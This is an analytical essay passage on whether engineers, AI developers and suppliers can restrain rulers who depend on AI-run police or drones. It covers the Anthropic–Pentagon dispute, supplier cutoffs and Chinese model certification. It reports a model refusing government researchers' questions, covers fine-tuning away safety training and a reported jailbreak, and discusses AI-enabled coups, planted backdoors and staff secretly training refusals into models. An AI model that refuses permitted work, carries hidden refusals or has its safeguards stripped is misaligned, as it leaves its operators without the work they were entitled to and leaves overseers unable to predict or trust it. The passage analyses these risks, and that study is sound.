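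On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, Putin signed a decree that promised young employees of accredited technology companies a deferment from conscription, along with subsidised mortgages for staff and cheap loans for their employers. The government capped the mortgage rate at 5 per cent, and a law that month cut the companies' profit tax to zero until the end of 2024. Putin ordered a partial mobilisation on 21 September, and two days later the defence ministry exempted graduates in certain technology jobs.

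In March 2022 an industry association told Russia's parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 of these workers had already left the country. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, put the number abroad at about 100,000, or a tenth of that workforce, and said that most of them still worked for Russian companies.

These measures show that the workers were scarce, but they may not show that the workers had any power over the ruler. The September exemption also covered staff at banks, telephone companies and important media outlets, which suggests that the government mainly wanted to keep payments, phones and broadcasts working. Shadayev's figures imply a workforce of about a million, very few of whom can have had anything to do with surveillance or weapons. Gunitsky and Schneier reply that a regime can't know which few engineers it will need, and can't train replacements quickly,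 so it has to keep the whole pool. That is a sensible reason for the policy, but a government short of doctors would have the same reason to keep them.

Russia has had little difficulty punishing people with technical skill, which suggests that their skill does not give them political power. The police arrested Ilya Sachkov, the founder of the cybersecurity company Group-IB, in 2021, and a court sentenced him to 14 years for treason in 2023. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk on treason charges, although Putin often boasts about Russia's hypersonic missiles. Their colleagues published an open letter warning that the arrests were driving young people out of the field. In 2024 courts sentenced two of the three, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years.

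The programmers' bargaining power in 2022 came mostly from their ability to leave. A ruler can take that away by confiscating passports, and Russia already restricts foreign travel for people who know state secrets, who would certainly include the engineers behind a machine police force. The Russian case suggests that skilled workers can win material benefits, at least while the border is open. It is weak evidence about betrayal, because an engineer who plans to hide a warning from the ruler has no reason to draw attention to himself by making demands.

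### Why the engineers might have little power

Even the original praetorians, who were armed, had limited power. The man who bought the throne from them in AD 193 kept it for 66 days. Septimius Severus then marched on Rome with the legions of the Danube, dismissed the whole guard and replaced it with his own soldiers. Engineers start from a weaker position because they command no troops. If an officer points a gun at them in the control room, they can offer him their knowledge of the software but can't use it to resist him.

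The engineers are also few, which makes them easier to watch than police. A regime can't put a reliable minder beside each of 10,000 officers, but with only 600 minders it could assign 20 to each of 30 engineers. Paying each engineer $1 million a year would cost $30 million, which is very little for an oil state. The regime could also house them in a guarded compound, keep their families close and imprison anyone who behaved strangely.

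The ruler could also use AI to watch the engineers. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate have quietly protected democracy, and that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out. Software that can detect a clerk delaying a file might also detect an engineer withholding an alert. It would probably be less reliable with the engineer, because only two or three people may ever do his job, whereas a slow clerk stands out among hundreds handling similar files. The ruler would also need someone to run the software.

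Watching an engineer also shows mainly where he goes and whom he meets. A minder standing behind his chair can see that he has changed a threshold but probably can't tell whether the change was honest. Minders protect a ruler much better against a conspiracy, because the engineer needs a partner. He gains nothing by disabling the palace's surveillance unless somebody is ready to seize the palace, and he has to find that person without an informer hearing about it.

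An engineer who helps a challenger also has to trust the challenger's promises. Nero's guards changed sides because their prefect had promised them a large payment in the name of Galba, the next emperor. Galba refused to pay, and the guards killed him seven months later. An unarmed engineer could not easily retaliate in this way. The challenger, once in power, also has good reason to replace an engineer who has already betrayed one ruler.

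The technicians who cut Gorbachev's telephone lines in 1991 had this subordinate role. They isolated him effectively, but they did it for the plotters and had no power of their own when the plot failed. Lian's point that seeing is not enforcing applies to engineers too, since controlling what a ruler sees is of little use without armed men to take advantage of it.

Machine enforcers could change this by supplying the armed force. Davidson and colleagues argue that plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. An engineer who can redirect a fleet of armed drones may not need a general's support, except while most of the regime's force is human, because the army would then fight his drones or arrest him. The case against the engineers' power is therefore strong today, but it would weaken with each police unit or regiment that the ruler replaced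 with machines.

### Stalin's physicists

Stalin's nuclear programme is probably the best historical comparison, because Stalin badly needed a few people whose work neither he nor his subordinates could judge. In August 1945 he put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge of the programme, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as scientific director. The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

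The scientists lived well by Soviet standards. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov that the country, though it had suffered greatly, could surely let several thousand people live very well, with their own dachas and cars. The physicists may also have protected their field. In 1949 party ideologists were preparing a conference to condemn parts of modern physics, as they had condemned genetics the year before. Holloway recounts that Kurchatov told Beria there could be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics, and that Stalin called the conference off. Stalin supposedly said that the physicists should be left in peace, since "we can always shoot them later". The story depends on later recollections. If it is true, the physicists won a concession, but one Stalin had to make anyway to get his bomb.

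The Soviet nuclear scientists gained no say in who ruled or how. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. Stalin let him leave the project and, according to one account, told Beria not to touch him. But Kapitsa was removed as head of his institute the next year and worked at his dacha until Stalin died. Even controlling the nuclear programme didn't save Beria. In June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, his rivals had army officers arrest him at a meeting in the Kremlin, and he was shot that December. The scientists carried on under the new leaders and tested a thermonuclear device less than seven weeks after the arrest. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design it, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians, and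 the tests resumed that September.

Beria's men worried constantly that the scientists were fooling them. Holloway quotes the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, who was preparing the plutonium for the first bomb when a group of generals and officials asked how he knew it wasn't iron. He told them to feel how warm it was. When one of them objected that anybody can heat iron, Aleksandrov said he could sit there until morning and see whether it cooled.

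The Soviet leaders had other checks too. Their spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and they chose to copy it for the first Soviet bomb because they knew it worked, although Kurchatov's team was working on a lighter, more powerful design of its own. After the explosion in August 1949, Beria telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 to ask whether the Soviet one had looked the same.

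A ruler with machine enforcers would lack such checks. One explosion could show Beria that the bomb worked, but no single test shows that a drone is loyal. A finished bomb also did nothing until somebody used it, and the physicists had no further influence over it, whereas engineers who maintain a model may alter it every month. Stalin's methods worked best where he could judge the product without understanding it. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whom Stalin's police arrested in 1937, designed a successful bomber as a prisoner, and test pilots could establish whether it flew. An imprisoned engineer might produce a model that passed all its tests and still failed the ruler.

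### Replacements, rivals and records

Engineers' power over a ruler depends first on how quickly he can replace them. Suppose he has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing power in any month, and that this rises to 0.5 per cent while his machines go without proper maintenance. If new staff need 18 months to learn the system, losing the old ones raises his risk over that period from 1.8 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and he would concede a great deal to avoid that. If they need two months, his risk over that period rises only from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent.

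Even then, the engineers have to bargain as a group. If any 20 of the 30 could keep the machines running, a strike would need at least 11 engineers. Organising one is dangerous in a police state, where the ruler could arrest the first two or three who talked about it. Betraying him may take only one engineer, or two if every change needs a second signature.

A rival team that can run the system makes the first team easier to dismiss, and if it also runs a separate warning system, the first team can't hide a march by itself. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of selling out to the challenger, independently of the other, the chance that both do so is 0.25 per cent. The Soviet Union opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1955, partly to give the first some competition. But the protection is much weaker if both teams use the same cameras and databases, because whoever runs those can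 deceive both teams. Two teams would also raise more false alarms than one, as rival auditors would.

The chance of getting caught matters most in an engineer's decision to betray the ruler. Suppose an engineer gains 10 if a challenger wins and keeps his promise, and loses 50 if the ruler survives and traces the sabotage to him. Challengers who win keep their promises half the time. If the challenger wins with probability *p* and the ruler traces sabotage with probability *d*, betrayal is worth 5*p* − 50(1 − *p*)*d* to the engineer. If *d* is only 0.05 because a late alert looks like an ordinary fault, he gains from helping any challenger with more than a one in three chance of winning. If the ruler were certain to trace the sabotage, the challenger would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning. A general who openly joins a march is also certain to be identified, although he usually stands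 to gain more than an engineer.

Good records would raise *d*. A system can log every change to its settings and attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If somebody later alters an entry, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. An aide who copied the latest code into a notebook every evening could detect any later change to the entries up to that point, without understanding the software. But the log would not show why an engineer changed a setting. If he raised the threshold from 80 to 85 and said that there had been too many false alarms, the log would confirm the change but not his reason for it.

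These remedies can also work against each other. Suppose a ruler doubles his staff from 30 engineers to 60 so that he can replace any of them. The engineers would have less power to bargain with him, but if each is disloyal with probability 0.01, as before, the chance that at least two are disloyal rises from 3.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. He could train the extra 30 and keep them away from the machines until he needed them, but they would then be learning to maintain a system they had never worked on.

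## What happens when a supplier refuses or is ordered to cut off service?

A ruler can arrest an engineer who stops work, but he has no such power over a foreign company. The company may forbid him to use its model for certain purposes, or its own government may order it to stop serving him. No supplier is known to have refused or cut off a machine police force, but suppliers have done so to an intelligence unit, an army at war and the Pentagon. In June 2026, an American order led one developer to withdraw its most capable models from all its customers.

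### Refusals, contracts and switches

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, write limits into the contract, or keep a switch that ends the customer's access. The customer needs to know whether he can see these limits in advance and whether he can undo them.

Suppose the developer of the ministry's curfew drones trained their model not to fire on unarmed people. The ministry's staff can't find this refusal by reading the weights, so they will discover it only when the model refuses, in a test or on the street. If the ministry holds the weights, it can probably remove the refusal by fine-tuning. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reports undoing the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. If the ministry rents the model on the developer's computers, it can only try rewording its instructions to get around the refusal, or ask the developer for a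 different model.

The ministry can read a contractual ban on lethal use before signing, but the software doesn't enforce it. If the supplier can't see what the drones do, the ministry can break the ban and hope that nobody tells the supplier. A supplier that did find out could sue, perhaps in the ruler's own courts, or stop supplying new versions.

A supplier can shut off a model only while the supplier, or a host that takes its instructions, is running it. A customer who rents the service knows he can lose it but can't know when. If he does, he can't restore access himself, so he needs his own copy of the weights or another supplier.

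A determined customer can therefore get around most limits unless the supplier keeps control of the running model. A ruler who rents his enforcers has to accept the supplier's conditions and its power to switch them off. Having his own copy of the model's weights would free him from much of both.

### Two uses the Pentagon said it did not want

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract term. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic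 could neither see nor control the deployed model, so the bans existed only in the contract. A monitor in Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

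Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should have no say in such matters, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that he had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Hegseth's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

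The two sides' stated positions differed more on who should be able to forbid military uses than on what the military should do. That difference still matters because a government can change or reinterpret the law, so a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses also agrees to any use that becomes lawful later.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. A commander would find that hard to accept mid-operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan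 leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide service without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

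Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. Replacing Claude took much longer than signing with OpenAI. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. By April the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to press reports that Lin cited.

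### Two courts on whether a refusal is sabotage

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. By the time Lin ruled, on 27 August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech. She also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the morning after Hegseth had formally declared the company a risk.

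The D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. It was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person" and doesn't mention an adversary. According to RedState, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so "with noble intentions". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought this training could constrain military operations whether or not Anthropic could access the model after delivery.

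The majority also had an example of a refusal. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and that the Pentagon feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling because she thought the law required malicious intent.

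On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under one law, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation under the other.

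Katsas's reasoning applies to every developer, not just Anthropic, because training determines what any model will and won't do, so every developer manipulates its model in his sense. If all suppliers pose the same risk, the government has to choose among them by how far it trusts them, and Lin found that its case rested on trust. Katsas's colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

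The Pentagon had much better means of checking Claude than most rulers would have. It had vetted Anthropic, and it and its cloud providers tested each new model without the company's supervision before approving it. It still argued that it could not rely on Anthropic. This may have been a pretext, as Lin believed, but the fear behind the argument is reasonable, because testing can reveal frequent refusals but might miss a rare one that first occurs in battle.

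### The order of 12 June

While this case was going on, the government also used its export control powers on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the company received a directive about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accounts of the directive's terms differ, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as suspending access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

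Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. To keep serving only Americans, a developer would have had to establish every user's nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that this would have included people who used the model through another company's software. Access returned at the end of the month.

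The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor, previously known weaknesses that other public models could find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was playing down the problem.

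This was the first known American export control on a particular frontier AI model, according to Mondaq. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier controls had concentrated on chips and the tools that power AI. Foreign customers who had worried about whether they could buy more processors now had to worry that they might lose a model they were already using, as happened on a Friday evening.

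Most customers could find a substitute because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. An office can work with an older model for two weeks, though some of its software may need changes. A ruler whose guards ran on Fable 5 would have had to replace it that evening with a model his staff had not tested in a coup.

Anthropic had fought one part of the US government in court for three months, but it obeyed an order from another part within hours. A foreign ruler who chooses a developer for its principles or its willingness to stand up to Washington would still be exposed to orders that the company has to obey.

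### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit without an order from its government. On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company said it did not look at its customers' data, so the ban had depended on the unit's honesty. Microsoft hired outside lawyers, who investigated using the company's own business records. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

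Microsoft took seven weeks to decide, but the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of a data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told reporters that Microsoft's decision did no harm to the army's capabilities. They had a motive to play down any harm, but Microsoft had also left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place.

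Microsoft had a contract term and the ability to cut off service, but it used neither against the surveillance until journalists reported it. Their reporting forced Microsoft to act, but it also gave the unit time to leave.

### Starlink and Planet Labs

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and lost their connection before reaching the ships. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk denied this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account.

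In either version, one businessman decided the matter within hours. Ukraine found other ways to attack, and its sea drones struck at Sevastopol that October and damaged the bridge to Crimea the following July. Its soldiers on land still relied on Starlink and had no comparable substitute. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave the American government more influence over the arrangement and left Ukraine dependent on both the company and that government.

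Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, withheld images during the 2026 war with Iran. In March it delayed releasing pictures of the region, eventually by two weeks, saying that adversaries might use them to attack American and allied forces. In April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request, though it might release some case by case. Planet needs an American licence to operate its satellites, so it had good reason to agree. Customers could still buy pictures from European and Chinese operators, but few of them photograph so much of the world so often.

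Those customers included journalists and researchers who were using the pictures to check the warring governments' claims about their strikes. In that case, the supplier's limit shielded states from scrutiny instead of restraining them.

### Does a refusal restrain the state or move power elsewhere?

Rulers have sometimes fallen because soldiers would not shoot. If machines replace the soldiers, that restraint disappears unless somebody builds it into the machines, and developers are in the best position to do so. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Such a refusal would have some advantages over a soldier's, because nobody could overcome it with intimidation or threats against family.

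Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" would then decide what a state may do. This is a serious argument in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Musk. A developer's refusal also covers every crowd at once, perhaps from another continent, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire judges the crowd in front of him and answers only for himself. If the developer misjudges, no drone will act even against an armed gang.

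Hegseth overstated Anthropic's power. The Pentagon could reject the company's conditions of sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so those conditions fell short of a veto. Musk's control of Starlink was closer to a veto, because he could decide the outcome while the boats were at sea.

A refusal also restrains a state only if no other supplier agrees to serve it. With invented numbers, suppose a ruler approaches five developers, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of refusing him. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so he has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts. Scruples have to be very common to protect anyone in this way, since even with a refusal probability of 0.95 he would succeed about 23 per cent of the time.

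A government can order all its suppliers to refuse at once, which would restrain a ruler much more than separate companies could, but it would do so for its own reasons. The June order concerned the security of the United States, and the request to Planet Labs came during a war. Neither concerned how foreign customers treated their citizens. A ruler who was useful to Washington could expect to keep his machines regardless of how he used them, but might lose them after a quarrel about something else.

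These cases suggest that a company's refusal mostly delays an abuse and makes it public, which has some value. Microsoft's decision confirmed part of what the journalists had reported, and Anthropic's refusal led to a public argument over two uses of AI that the Pentagon might otherwise have settled by contract. OpenAI also felt the need to announce similar limits, whether or not they prove effective. But when a supplier could stop the customer at once, as in the Starlink case, the power to decide had moved from the customer to the supplier or its government.

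That power to stop a machine is particularly dangerous to a ruler, because whoever can switch off the guards during a coup can decide who wins. The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model betrays his master by doing nothing. A company can similarly betray a ruler by switching off the drones that guard his palace, even though it can't make them arrest anybody.

### From Washington to a dictatorship

The American dispute was public because Anthropic could publish its position, sue the government and obtain the government's internal memos. A developer inside a dictatorship could do none of this safely. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that even an elected government may consider compelling a company that refuses. An autocrat could do so with a simple order, so open refusals by domestic developers would probably be rare and brief.

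A ruler who threatens developers with prison for refusing would get less warning of their objections. Anthropic told the Pentagon in writing, months before the deadline, which two uses it would not accept. A developer who expects prison for saying such a thing will keep quiet, and if his staff object strongly enough, they may secretly train the model to refuse. The ruler would then find out when his machines disobeyed.

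The Washington ruling could have a weaker effect of the same kind in the United States. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They feared developers would drop their safeguards. Developers might instead keep them but stop advertising them, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about the models it buys.

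The cases carry over more directly to an autocrat who buys from an American company, because the same parties could cut off his service. American courts would be unlikely to order the government to restore a foreign interior ministry's drones, since one deferred to it even when an American company sued. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, and found that the balance favored the government.

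A cutoff could be more dangerous for an autocrat who relies on machine enforcers than it was for the customers in these cases, who lost an analyst, a communications link or a source of pictures but kept their soldiers. He could be without his enforcers for longer than a coup takes. Anthropic's June suspension lasted more than two weeks, while the Moscow coup of 1991 was over in three days. He might still think the risk worth taking, because companies want his money, their governments often want his friendship, and every customer in these cases survived the interruption.

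## Does building its own models and chips free China's leadership from the problem?

An order from Washington can't switch off machines that run on a ruler's own model and his own chips. China is closer to having such machines than any other dictatorship. But its leaders don't build the technology themselves. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI develop the leading Chinese models, and the state decides whether the public may use them.

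The state exercises this control mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists three overlapping sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023). To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to register it and submit a safety assessment. China therefore already certifies models, as a ruler with machine enforcers would need to.

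### What the assessment tests

The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, all concerning the content of a model's training data or answers. Eight are mostly political, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, and twelve are commercial offences or violations of people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

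To assess a model, the company compiles at least 2,000 questions that might draw out such content. Testers pick at least 1,000 at random and check the answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

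Every bad answer counts the same, so a model that gave 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions would pass whether those answers contained crude stereotypes or calls for revolt. Companies can tolerate that failure rate in a chatbot, partly because they also filter what users type, but a drone that disobeyed one order in ten would be useless.

The standard requires a company to inspect its model regularly for backdoors and deal with any it finds. But an assessor checks this by reading the company's technical plans and training records, to confirm that the company has a method for finding backdoors and has recorded using it. An engineer who planted a backdoor might also have written those records. After an important update, the company reassesses the model itself.

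Companies do much of the testing. Under a 2024 version of the requirements, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, they must conduct the assessment and submit a report when they register. Officials also run tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and that its staff had conducted one audit in a company's conference room.

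DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the 2025 standard used to test their models, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* describes an institute under the industry ministry recruiting companies to help build a benchmark for the same 31 risks. Most regulators of a new technology need this kind of help, but it means that the state relies partly on AI companies for its ability to examine their models.

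### Right answers and rival Communists

This standard covers services to the public, so it would not apply to a model that only the police use. When a public service is used for policing, the company must take protective measures that suit the risk, but the standard contains no test of whose orders a model follows.

Applying the existing tests to machine enforcers would not help much. The people best placed to overthrow a Chinese leader are other senior Communists, who would want a model to give the same answers about socialism, Taiwan and the Party's history as the leader does. On 6 October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong died, his successor Hua Guofeng had the leadership's own guards arrest Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies. Both sides claimed to be Mao's true heirs, so machine guards loyal to either side could have passed the 2025 assessment with the same score.

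A model trained to defend the Party in thousands of answers may come to favour the Party in other situations too, which would be useful to the leadership against a democratic uprising. But in a struggle between Party factions, such as the one in 1976 that led to the arrest of the Gang of Four, the model would have to decide which faction represented the Party.

A model can also learn politically acceptable speech from a source with no loyalty to the Party. Roth, in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of using Claude*, reported Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek had used Claude to generate "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions". If the allegation is true, an American model helped train a Chinese one to follow China's censorship rules.

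### Police requests that reached Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic made a more serious allegation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, and relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

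Some of these requests came from people doing the state's most sensitive work. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force thought they were using DeepSeek. They were making a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. A Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the armed forces, supplied surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

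Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't check its traffic records, but Beijing seems to have taken the claim seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the internet regulator was investigating the two companies. The regulator first summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that officials interviewed executives and staff at the two companies' offices because Beijing feared that military and police information had reached the United States.

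If Anthropic is right, Chinese police engineers chose a domestic model and got an American one, and an American company could read what they sent and cut off their access. Registering a model doesn't guarantee that customers who ask for it will get it. The reported investigation began after a foreign competitor published its findings, which suggests that China's own checks had missed the practice or had not led anyone to act on it.

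A police force can prevent this particular substitution by running its own copy of a model on a closed network. This is practical because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the police would still depend on their own technicians.

Chinese developers may also depend on American models to train their own. Anthropic accused Alibaba of training its Qwen models on Claude's answers, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the company. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a similar report about the latest DeepSeek and Moonshot models, but nobody has independently verified that report. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way.

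Training a Chinese model on Claude's answers gives Anthropic no access to that model, so Anthropic could not switch off a drone that ran on it. But the company could make the next model harder to build. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data taken this way by 90 to 99 per cent.

### What the army is buying

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, systems that recognise people by their face or walk, and tools for making and detecting fake videos. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons.

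According to CSET, China's army sees software that advises commanders as a way to compensate for weak officers. One possible reason they are weak is that the leadership trades competence for loyalty when it promotes them. Good software might let the leadership keep promoting loyal officers without losing as many battles. But an officer who needs the software because his own judgement is poor will also be bad at noticing when its advice is wrong or someone has tampered with it.

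Domestic models have become part of this effort. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters saw about a dozen such tenders from that year but could not verify all of those Jamestown found. Reuters saw only one tender that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show only what the army wants to buy, and much of it may never reach a unit.

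The models are not entirely domestic either. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and others, many of which had been trained on American-designed chips. The chips' designers have no control over these models now, but training the next generation will also require chips.

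Many companies adapt and connect these systems. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions, but about three-quarters of all organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. One private supplier is DataExa, which Hong Wanfu founded in 2014. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that its customers include a commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, and that it launched a military AI agent called MilClaw in March 2026.

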